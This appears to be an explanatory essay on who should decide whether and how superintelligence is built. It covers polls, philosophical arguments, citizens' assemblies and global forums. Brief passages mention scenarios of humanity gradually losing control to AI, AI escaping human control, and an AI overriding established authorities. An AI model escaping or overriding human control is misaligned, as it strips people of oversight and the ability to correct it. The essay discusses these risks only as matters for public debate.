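People can say they fear AI without treating it as a priority. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but being concerned about a possibility is different from expecting it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction. Only 6 percent of voters put AI among their top two issues, and nearly everyone who expected extinction chose other issues. They may think extinction is far away, feel powerless, or not quite believe what they told the pollster. The worries that have grown are often about more immediate effects. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Eugenie Park, 2026) describes an October survey of 5,273 adults in which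 concern about AI's effects on the environment and on schools rose sharply, with young adults driving the increase.

Meanwhile, 46 percent of respondents to the 2025 Bryson Gillette survey used AI tools at least weekly. Even so, the public remains worried about work. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 70 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56 percent a year earlier. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that Gallup sees the same pattern across countries, with wealthy countries that have many daily users tending to be more fearful. Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West." Within the United States, however, daily users are more open than most to unrestricted development. These findings are compatible, because fear in rich countries may have little to do with how much any one person uses AI.

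Daily use of chatbots doesn't show consent to superintelligence, though an enthusiast might say that what people do is more honest than what they tell pollsters. Someone who asks a chatbot to fix a letter has shown only that today's product is useful to them. They may also use it because their colleagues do and they have to keep up, while still wishing that everyone would slow down. And people who object to superintelligence can't opt out of it by not using chatbots.

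## Why should more people take part, and what speaks against it?

Supporters of a wider debate give three reasons: people who bear a risk should have a say in it, a varied group notices errors that a uniform one misses, and engineers have no special authority on what makes a future good. At least one speaker inside the singularity movement was making all three arguments by 2007. Most objections concern how people would take part. They don't refute the modest conclusion that engineers shouldn't choose humanity's goals alone, but they make it hard to say who should.

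### Three arguments

The argument from consent is the simplest. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, imagines a fertilizer company in Toronto announcing a compound that might explode by itself and kill everyone in North America. The authorities would rush to stop it. Yet the heads of AI companies say that superintelligence might kill everyone on Earth, and they go on trying to build it. In steps, the argument is:

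1. People who bear a serious risk should have a say in whether anyone takes it.
2. Building superintelligence would put everyone at serious risk.
3. So everyone should have a say in whether anyone builds it.

People can have a say in a decision without each having a veto, which would let one person block any dam or power station. Torres complains that the public has no part at all in the decision about superintelligence. In 2016, Altman told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning to let much of the world elect representatives to a governance board, but no such election has taken place. Torres rejects promises of democracy after superintelligence arrives. By then, people could vote only on how to live with a choice that somebody else had made. But Torres is too quick to add that "of course" people don't want the future on offer. About half the Americans in the 2025 Bryson Gillette survey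 would have accepted superhuman AI on some terms, so nobody can be sure what people want without asking them.

The argument from knowledge doesn't depend on anyone's rights:

1. People with similar backgrounds tend to overlook the same things.
2. Most people in the singularity debate have had similar backgrounds.
3. So people with other backgrounds would notice some of what the debate has missed.

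A small calculation shows why variety can matter more than numbers. Suppose each person who examines a plan has a 10 percent chance of noticing a given flaw. If 20 people look independently, the chance that at least one of them notices it is

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88.

Now suppose all 20 have the same training, which gives them a 20 percent chance of noticing half the flaws and no chance of noticing the rest. Each person still notices 10 percent on average, but the group's chance falls to

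0.5 × (1 − 0.8²⁰) = 0.49,

and no number of similar people could raise it above 0.5. One newcomer able to see some of the other flaws would help more than a thousand people like those already there.

The argument from purpose is about goals:

1. Whether a future is good depends on values as well as facts.
2. Skill at building machines gives nobody special authority about values.
3. So the people who build the machines shouldn't choose the future for everyone else.

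AI safety researchers try to align AI with human intentions, which led a writer at Common Dreams, a progressive news site, to ask "aligned with whom?" A machine that perfectly obeyed a dictator would be a disaster for most people. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a big AI lab who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He would have preferred a different outcome, but he thought this one much better than everyone dying. Others in San Francisco call this "handover" and count it as a success. Most Americans in the Blue Rose poll, however, wanted humans to make all major decisions. The lab employee may know far more than they do about what is coming, but that doesn't make him a better judge of whether it is desirable.

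### A call from inside the movement

Jamais Cascio, an American futurist, spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in September 2007 (*Jamais Argues for an Open Source Singularity*, IEET, 2007). In the text of the talk, also published by IEET, he said that if a singularity was as transformative as his audience believed, it would be "profoundly unethical" to bring it about without including everyone it affected. He wanted millions of people to search the software for flaws. He also warned that talk of "friendly AI" would be meaningless if only "the few hundred of us in this room" decided what it meant.

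Cascio argued that programmers build their own assumptions into code, often without noticing. In one of his examples, users of a virtual world can't make a body that looks like their own because the designers offer only the fantasies of "perpetual adolescents". Even a machine that later rewrote itself would start from its makers' choices. He called Kurzweil's books a solid first step toward a public debate. He admitted he didn't know how to make the singularity democratic, but thought believers should start on that early and work at least as hard on it as on the singularity itself.

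Cascio had been making part of this case for years. In *Open the Future* (2004), he recalls debating Bill Joy in April 2000. Joy wanted an international authority to control technologies such as AI and nanotechnology. Cascio replied that restrictions would push the work to secretive agencies, sects and corporations, while publishing designs would let millions of people look for defenses.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had given away his own visualization software and liked the community that grew up around it. In *Open Source AI*, he compared AI designers to politicians and company directors, who act on behalf of others and may be tempted to serve themselves. He argued that the designers of superhuman AI would be acting for all of humanity "whether they like it or not", so people needed to see the designs. He was also puzzled by the Singularity Institute,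 because Yudkowsky had expressed contempt for politics but wanted strict constraints on AI. Hibbard asked who would enforce those constraints if governments didn't.

Hibbard feared that AI would let a small group dominate everyone else, and some futurists still fear this. *The Oligarch Control Problem* (dw2 blog, 2025) argues that the few people who will control near-human-level AI deserve as much attention as the problem of controlling the AI itself.

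Cascio and Hibbard both treated open code as a form of democracy, but it is only partly that. A farmer gains no power from downloading a program she can't read. Tech Policy Press' *The participatory turn* defines participation more strictly, as an informed, meaningful and powerful say over technology. Open code also doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine it. The Heartbleed flaw, which exposed passwords on many of the world's secure websites, sat in public code for two years before researchers reported it in 2014. Publication also helps attackers. Cascio expected defenders to outnumber them, which is plausible for software, where a repair can reach everyone within days. It is much less plausible for an engineered virus, because vaccines take months to make and distribute.

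### Plurality instead of singularity

Cascio wanted more people to shape the singularity, but other writers reject it as a goal. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) proposes "plurality", a future in which many kinds of people and tools develop in different directions and cooperate. The paper calls this "an ecology rather than an eschatology". Kate Crawford was one of its seven authors, three of whom had posts at Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer.

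They argue that trying to build a machine that surpasses people on its own concentrates power. If engineers judge a machine by how well it works without people, they have reason to spend as much as possible on it and involve as few people as possible in making it. By their account, Microsoft put $1 billion into developing GPT-3 through OpenAI in one year, when OpenAI had about 150 employees. That is nearly $7 million per employee, roughly the ratio of investment to staff at Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, in 1975. They would rather fund tools that help people work together, as Wikipedia does.

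They also called the dominant approach unproductive, a criticism that looks much less plausible now that such systems prove famous theorems. Their warning about concentration has proved much more accurate, since few companies can afford to train the largest models.

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, offers plurality as a direct answer to Kurzweil. Tang suggests asking whether each new technology serves diverse people working together or centralizes power. The same language model could do either. A town could use it to summarize thousands of residents' comments and show where they agree, or to replace the meeting where they would have talked. Tang's question is a good guide to using AI, but following it wouldn't protect the town if a company elsewhere built superintelligence badly.

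People who want to build general intelligence disagree about what it is. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that no definition can be neutral, because "intelligent", like "healthy", both describes and expresses approval. The tests that companies and researchers have proposed reflect different judgments about which abilities matter.

| Proposed by | Test | What it leaves out |
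|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Unpaid work, such as raising one's own children |
| Mustafa Suleyman and a co-author | Turn $100,000 into $1 million in several months | Abilities that don't make money |
| Steve Wozniak, co-founder of Apple | Make coffee in an average American home | Most mental work |
| A Google DeepMind team | Reach set levels of performance on a range of non-physical tasks | Making the coffee |

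A machine that proved the Riemann hypothesis but couldn't make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen would score well on the last test and fail Wozniak's. The answer to when AI will reach "human level" therefore depends partly on what the person asking values. Once people agree on a test, though, whether a machine passes is a matter of fact. A machine could also be dangerous without passing any of these tests.

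### Forecasts, time and knowledge

The main objections to a wider debate weaken different arguments for it.

| Objection | Weakens consent? | Weakens knowledge? | Weakens purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forecast is true or false whoever makes it | No | Yes | No |
| Most people lack the time or knowledge | Yes | Yes | A little |
| Delay costs lives | Yes | No | No |
| Representatives may speak for few people | Yes | No | A little |
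| A majority may impose its values | A little | No | Yes |
| Inclusion can lend legitimacy to decisions already made | Yes | A little | Yes |

Scott Alexander replied to Cathy O'Neil that describing futurists doesn't refute them. His reply limits the argument from knowledge for including more people. It doesn't affect the arguments from consent and purpose, because even with a perfect forecast of a risk, people would still have to decide whether to accept it.

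Whether a forecast about technology comes true depends somewhat on who believes it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the Czech philosopher Jedlička (2026) gives the example of a bank that fails because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. Similarly, investors who expect superintelligence pay for the chips that might bring it closer. Jedlička also examines two scenarios in which people gradually lose control to AI, and finds that both show society sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The argument from knowledge predicts gaps of this kind. But a few sociologists might be enough to fill this one, so the argument supports a more varied group of experts better than it supports mass participation.

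In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes involving more people directly in more decisions about AI. One of his five objections is that participation uses a lot of resources, which is a strong argument against involving everybody. If every American adult spent one hour on superintelligence, that would take about 260 million hours, or 130,000 years of full-time work. A citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lot to mirror the population, would need far less time. For example, a hundred people meeting for 40 hours would use 4,000 hours. Tang and the political theorist Hélène Landemore have proposed such an assembly on AI.

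Lack of knowledge is a harder problem, since people can't meaningfully agree to a risk they don't understand. James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities in Ireland, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025) that they understand enough. Citizens can decide whether police should use crime-predicting software without knowing how engineers train it, he says, just as they can debate transport without understanding engines. Superintelligence is a harder case, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 in 1,000 should probably choose differently from someone who puts it at 1 in 5, even if they have the same values. Ordinary people can't easily tell which estimate is right, but experts disagree by at least that much, so the people now making the decisions don't know either.

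In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reject eight skeptical arguments as misconceptions but acknowledge that people still disagree about what "democratizing AI" means. It can mean giving more people access to AI, letting more people help build it, or giving the public power over the rules. Objections to one of these may not apply to the others.

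### What delay would cost

Bostrom's 2014 book gave many people their reasons for caution, but he has since made a strong case for hurrying. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. He considers only people who are alive now, all of whom will die without some great medical advance. In his simplest model, building superintelligence raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97 percent. One can get this result by assuming that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. If p is the chance that everyone dies at once, building it raises life expectancy when

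(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any p below about 0.97.

Bostrom doesn't recommend accepting such odds. In a forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stresses that he has left out other important factors. In his more detailed models, it is often best to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before full deployment, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026).

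The same way of counting can also justify waiting. About 60 million people, or 0.7 percent of the world's 8.2 billion, die each year. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, a year's delay would still save lives on balance if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. Nobody knows whether a public debate would make AI that much safer. But nobody has to stop work to hold a debate, and companies could keep developing AI for medicine even if the public voted to postpone superintelligence.

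The objection weakens the argument from consent, but not the argument from purpose, because waiting also carries a risk that the people who would die waiting haven't agreed to. Bostrom's result depends on leaving out future generations and measuring people's interests in years of healthy life. Many parents care more about their children's future than about extra centuries for themselves, and Bostrom accepts that people have such preferences. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls the case for speed "abhorrent" under present circumstances. At 58, he has more to gain than a younger person from an early end to ageing, but he worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

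### Who speaks, and does anyone listen?

Organizers who invite outsiders have to choose which ones. *To democratize or not to democratize AI?* favors using local knowledge but recommends care about who takes part and in which decisions. If a disability campaigner points out that a design assumes everyone can hear, she is right or wrong regardless of how many people she represents, so the argument from knowledge still holds. But she can't consent on behalf of disabled people who never chose her, and they may not share her values. The Indigenous scholars who met in Hawaii said openly that they didn't speak for their communities, so their paper can't count as those communities' consent.

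Elections let people choose their representatives, but *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* warns against a kind of democracy that looks for the majority's idea of the good life and pushes minorities to go along with it. If engineers have no special authority about values, a bare majority of voters has none either, and the people they outvote still bear the risk. Separating shared choices from private ones would help. Nobody can opt out of a machine that might kill everyone, so people have to decide about it together, but each patient can decide whether to take a drug that slows ageing. Brain implants are harder to classify, because one worker's implant could put another out of work.

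Consultation can also make a decision look fairer than it was. A company that had already ordered the chips could choose the participants, write the questions and announce that it had listened. The company would still have chosen the goals, and the participants would not have consented to anything, because saying no would have had no effect. Its engineers might still learn something useful from the meeting. Cascio's advice to start early would help, and organizers could also say in advance what result would make them stop.

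### Does talk of inevitability shut people out?

O'Sullivan argues that talk of superintelligence has narrowed politics. Once people accept that it is coming, they stop asking whether anyone should build it. Executives who warn of catastrophe can then present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, who need huge investments and little regulation. He thinks the usual forecast of five to 20 years suits them because it is close enough to justify the spending while still delaying accountability. He adds that President Biden's executive order on AI mentioned labor and discrimination, but placed its strongest obligations on developers of very large models.

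Cascio complained in 2004 that both enthusiasts and alarmists treated people as helpless. But he also expected treaties against a singularity to fail, because no country would risk falling behind its rivals. That comes close to saying a singularity is inevitable because of competition rather than technology.

O'Sullivan is right that there is no scientific consensus. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, who reviewed 81 papers on existential risk from AI, describe the idea that AI could escape human control as highly contested. But many people who warn of superintelligence want more public control. According to Arc, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares call for a worldwide, indefinite ban on frontier AI research, which only governments could enforce. In September 2026, Blueprint for Free Speech's *Out of control* reported that industry insiders were demanding enforceable treaties and a global licensing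 regime. That month, Amodei published an essay calling on the leading labs to slow down. Goertzel's *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026) recounts that Altman and Musk quickly co-signed the essay and that the White House pushed back. According to Sanders, Altman said in December that limits on self-improving AI seemed more important to him than letting everyone use new models before OpenAI used them for automated research.

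O'Sullivan suggests requiring developers to demonstrate safety before deployment and setting international limits on the most dangerous research. He and many of the people he criticizes therefore agree on what governments should do, though he disagrees with them about their motives. His worry about who decides still applies to some of their proposals, such as an agreement among the labs to slow down. Goertzel, a longtime AI developer, is skeptical of Amodei's plan and calls it "precalculatedly abortive".

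Teslo, who had recently moved to San Francisco, is convinced that people in the labs mean what they say about superintelligence. She blames the narrowness of the debate partly on outsiders, some of them very intelligent, who dismissed the subject. If she is right, critics who call superintelligence hype may also have kept people out of the debate, since few people will spend time discussing a machine they think will never exist.

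## What happened when wider publics were brought in?

Since 2022, companies, governments and universities have asked tens of thousands of people what they want from AI. People without technical training have made sensible and fairly detailed recommendations. But organizers have mostly asked them about narrow questions, such as how a chatbot should behave, and hardly ever about whether anyone should build superintelligence. *Stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle* describes a review of 80 participatory projects, the vast majority of which consulted particular communities on narrow points of implementation and gave them no real power to decide.

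### Forty people in Lausanne

EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held a citizens' assembly for French-speaking Switzerland with the University of Geneva in November 2025. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the assembly from the first letter to the final vote.

The Swiss statistical office drew 7,000 addresses at random, balanced by age and sex, for letters of invitation. Of the recipients, 734 filled in a questionnaire about AI, and 177 of those volunteered to take part for four days. The organizers then filled 40 places by a weighted lottery, which gives better odds to people from groups with too few volunteers. About 49 percent of the volunteers had a university-level education, compared with 15 of the 40 participants (37.5 percent). To get that result in a single draw, the organizers would have needed to give each of the roughly 87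 graduates about a 17 percent chance of selection and each of the other 90 or so volunteers about 28 percent.

Weighting can correct only for traits that organizers measure. Nine in ten invitees never replied, perhaps partly because the subject put them off. Very few of the final members were unemployed, and most came from households with enough money, so the assembly may have heard little from the people with the most to lose from automation.

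On the first day, the members agreed on rules for discussion, heard an introduction to AI from EPFL professor Marcel Salathé, and talked with two members of the national parliament. On the second day, they heard more experts, listed their concerns in small groups and voted, which left eight clusters of issues. They cut these to five on the third day, and five groups each wrote goals for one issue. On the last day, they drafted proposals, settled disagreements by vote and edited the wording together.

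The report lists 20 proposals. The members wanted a federal AI office, a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, and an independent body to audit AI. They also wanted more money for sports clubs, scouts and theater, so that people would keep meeting one another.

The members chose the issues themselves, so they were free to question the goal of AI development, and to some extent they did. In their opening statement, they call AI a "good servant, bad master" and ask for limits on what AI systems can decide on their own. But none of their proposals mentions superintelligence, even though 63 percent of the people who answered the questionnaire were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. The program may explain this, since the talks described in the report covered how AI works, what resources it needs, Swiss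 projects and regulation. The members might have picked a different set of five issues if they had also heard from Yudkowsky or from someone who thinks he is wrong.

The choice of host may have mattered too. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but an EPFL professor gave the main lecture, and one proposal is for lasting public funding of AI research at institutions such as EPFL. Members also viewed AI more favorably at the end than at the start. This may be because they had learned more about it, but there was no comparison group to show how much the lectures contributed. The proposals are not binding, and EPFL calls them a "working basis" for further debate.

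### Rules for chatbots

The AI companies' own trials were larger but narrower in scope. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to vote on rules for a chatbot and suggest their own. Anthropic turned the most widely supported rules into a "constitution", a list of principles, and trained a research model on it. According to Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), that model gave less biased answers in some areas than one trained on the company's own principles.

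The exercise had one clear effect on a product. In 2024, Anthropic added a principle from the public version, about respecting disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude models. But a small internal team, with input from the model and a few outside experts, wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026. Anthropic has also had an AI interview nearly 81,000 people about how they use AI and what they hope to use it for, but all of them were Claude users.

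OpenAI paid ten teams in 2023 to develop ways of gathering public input. Landemore, who advised the program, complains that it stayed far smaller than OpenAI's reach could have supported. Meta did more to test whether discussion changes minds. Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI* describes a forum with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, who answered the same questions before and after deliberating. Another 1,108 people answered both times without deliberating, so the organizers could separate the effect of deliberation from changes that would have happened anyway. Most participants accepted chatbots that seem human or remember earlier conversations, as long as users know about it.

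The Collective Intelligence Project now runs regular online consultations called Global Dialogues. Its *Democracy and AI* reports that the six held in 2025 drew more than 10,000 participants from over 70 countries. Some of the questions touched on who should be in charge. Fifty-eight percent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local representatives, but only 28 percent thought an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome. Many people evidently have a low opinion of their politicians but still don't want a machine to overrule them.

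The project lists Meta, the AI company Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes among those that used the results, mainly to test assumptions and plan evaluations of AI models. It doesn't name any decision that they reversed. In a separate exercise, about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives reached more than 70 percent agreement across political groups on what counts as political bias in an AI, an encouraging sign that the public may not be too divided to write rules.

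### Juries, panels and written comments

Elsewhere, organizers have usually given a panel one field or one law to consider. An Irish patients' organization convened a jury on AI in healthcare, and the jury called for strong legislation, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). Tech Policy Press' *Public Participation Is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* describes an American assembly that met by video for eight days, heard eight experts, and considered AI systems built from data such as health records and pictures of faces. In Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, participants discussed the provisions of a Colorado law on automated decisions about jobs, housing and healthcare.

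| Trial | Participants | Subject | Could they question the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, 2025 | 40, by weighted lottery | Whatever members chose | Yes, and they did so briefly |
| Anthropic, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for a chatbot | No |
| Meta's chatbot forum | 1,545 in four countries | How chatbots should behave | No |
| Global Dialogues, 2025 | More than 10,000 in over 70 countries | Hopes, fears and rules for AI | In part |
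| Ireland, 2024 | 24, chosen to mirror the population | AI in healthcare | Only within healthcare |
| American assembly | 40, chosen at random, from 21 states | AI built on personal data | Only for those uses |
| Stanford, 2025 | 202 nationally and 52 in Colorado | A state law | No |

Governments have occasionally convened such panels themselves. Missions Publiques reports that Belgium's government did so during its 2024 presidency of the European Union, bringing together randomly selected citizens over three weekends. In June 2026, an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a national citizens' assembly on AI and digital technology (Fine Gael, *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

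More often, governments invite written comments. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares how Australia, Colombia and the United States did this. None of the three made a special effort to reach a varied group of people, and much of what people wrote was not reflected in policy.

### The missing reply

If publics are to guide AI, it matters how much their preferences differ. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* with 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, chosen to be representative of each country's population. Each person saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot and picked the best of four replies to each, three of which the researchers had selected to reflect different values. Someone grieving, for instance, might prefer religious comfort or secular advice.

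Preferences varied widely within all five countries, while the typical person in each was near the middle. A delegate who spoke for "India" would therefore misrepresent many Indians. The 21 AI models in the study varied far less. Nearly all leaned toward secular values and individual self-expression, and their English replies matched only 41 percent of people's preferences.

This is a problem for any company that trains a model by asking people to choose among its replies. When the researchers generated four replies in the usual way, at least one reflected traditional values only 15 percent of the time, on average. Asking the model for four replies with diverse values raised that to 60 percent. The researchers used this second method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons.

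People can't choose a religious reply if nobody shows them one, however many take part. Consultations have the same weakness, because someone who must choose between two rules for a chatbot can't answer that the company should stop building more powerful chatbots.

### Who had a seat in 2026

The official forums had broader agendas but little power. The India AI Impact Summit in February, like earlier summits in its series, could not bind the governments and companies that attended. In July, the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, open to all 193 member states. It drew 2,200 participants from more than 100 countries, according to Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). Civil society groups and academics could attend, but participants in a follow-up session still asked for more than symbolic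 inclusion.

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UN received over 1,500 written submissions before the dialogue. Governments ranked building up countries' own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A meeting of governments alone would therefore have had different priorities. The dialogue is limited to discussion, and its mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

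The UN's scientific panel has 40 experts from all regions of the world, with Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. They chose not to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicize the panel's evidence. That may well protect the panel's credibility, but it leaves the choice of goals to others.

Company heads had better access. In June they joined the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, for a working lunch, and in July several joined a new UN-backed commission alongside heads of state. In late September, executives met President Trump in Washington and signed a voluntary "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Of these meetings, the one in Washington came closest to the question of the goal and had the fewest participants. Trump had earlier threatened to use criminal and regulatory powers against companies that tried to slow AI down. In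 *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects that a few officials and executives were setting the pace of a dangerous technology without a public vote or a law.

In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (Davies), campaigners propose as a remedy that forums such as the UN dialogue create "docking points", where officials commit to considering the conclusions of citizens' assemblies around the world. The campaigners took a case book of more than 80 participation projects to Geneva, where it was the centerpiece of an exhibition stand (Connected by Data, 2026).

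### A stag hunt with a witness

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026) call for an assembly to help set the pace of AI development. They wrote it in September, after Amodei, Altman and Musk had all endorsed slowing down. They argue that the executives can't slow down just by agreeing to, because each lab fears the others, and Washington and Beijing fear each other. American labs and officials also cite China as their main reason to reject binding rules, so an agreement between the two governments would remove that excuse.

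They compare the situation to a stag hunt, a parable from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. If any of them leaves to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, the stag escapes. Each hunter would rather share the stag, and would leave only for fear that someone else will. The stag stands for a pace slow enough to make AI safe, and the hare for the lead that one lab or country could gain by racing on.

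Suppose a share of the stag is worth 4 and a hare is worth 1. With one partner, a hunter should stay if the partner is more than 25 percent likely to stay. With five partners who decide independently, each with probability q of staying, the hunter should stay only if

4 × q⁵ > 1,

which requires q to be above about 0.76. The hunters want the same things as before, but they need far more trust.

Landemore and Tang suggest two things: a way to verify what each lab is doing, and a witness whom all sides believe. Independent evaluators with access to the labs' systems could do the verifying. But the labs engage those evaluators and define the risk thresholds, so a rival government has little reason to trust their verdict. The witness would be an assembly that represented humanity and was independent of labs and governments. Choosing its members by lottery would make it harder to pack with allies,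 but they would still depend on experts to tell them what was happening inside a model.

The argument depends on the players preferring the stag. If a government thinks winning the race would be worth 5, it will race even when it fully trusts everyone else. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, and a witness can't change that. At least some officials seem to prefer racing. Austin quotes one at the Federal Trade Commission: "We need to win this SI race absolutely, and we are winning."

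A global assembly is feasible. In 2026, 105 people from more than 60 countries met online twice a week for seven weeks to discuss food and climate (Democracy Without Borders, 2026). But if organizers filled 105 seats strictly by population, about 18 would go to people in China and four to Americans. American officials might not accept that allocation, and the Chinese members might not feel free to criticize their government.

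It is also unclear who would convene it. In her August essay, Landemore proposed a quick consultation through the big companies' chatbots, followed by online deliberations between people, and then local and national assemblies leading to a global one. She would ask people what they want AI to do and what it should never be allowed to do, which is a question about the goal. But the companies under scrutiny would run the first stage, and their models would be used to summarize the answers. She acknowledges that these models' answers often reflect more extreme values than the average person's. She sees the UN as the natural convener of the final assembly, although its own dialogue on AI has only one more meeting scheduled.

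The result would not be binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments face some consequences for ignoring. She suggests that countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint research or to chips. That threat would work on most countries but would have little effect on the United States, which has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers.

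*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests narrower jobs for an assembly. It could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and judge afterward whether institutions acted legitimately. Neither job would require it to make decisions at the speed of a crisis, but officials would have to accept the limits before knowing which of their plans the limits would rule out.
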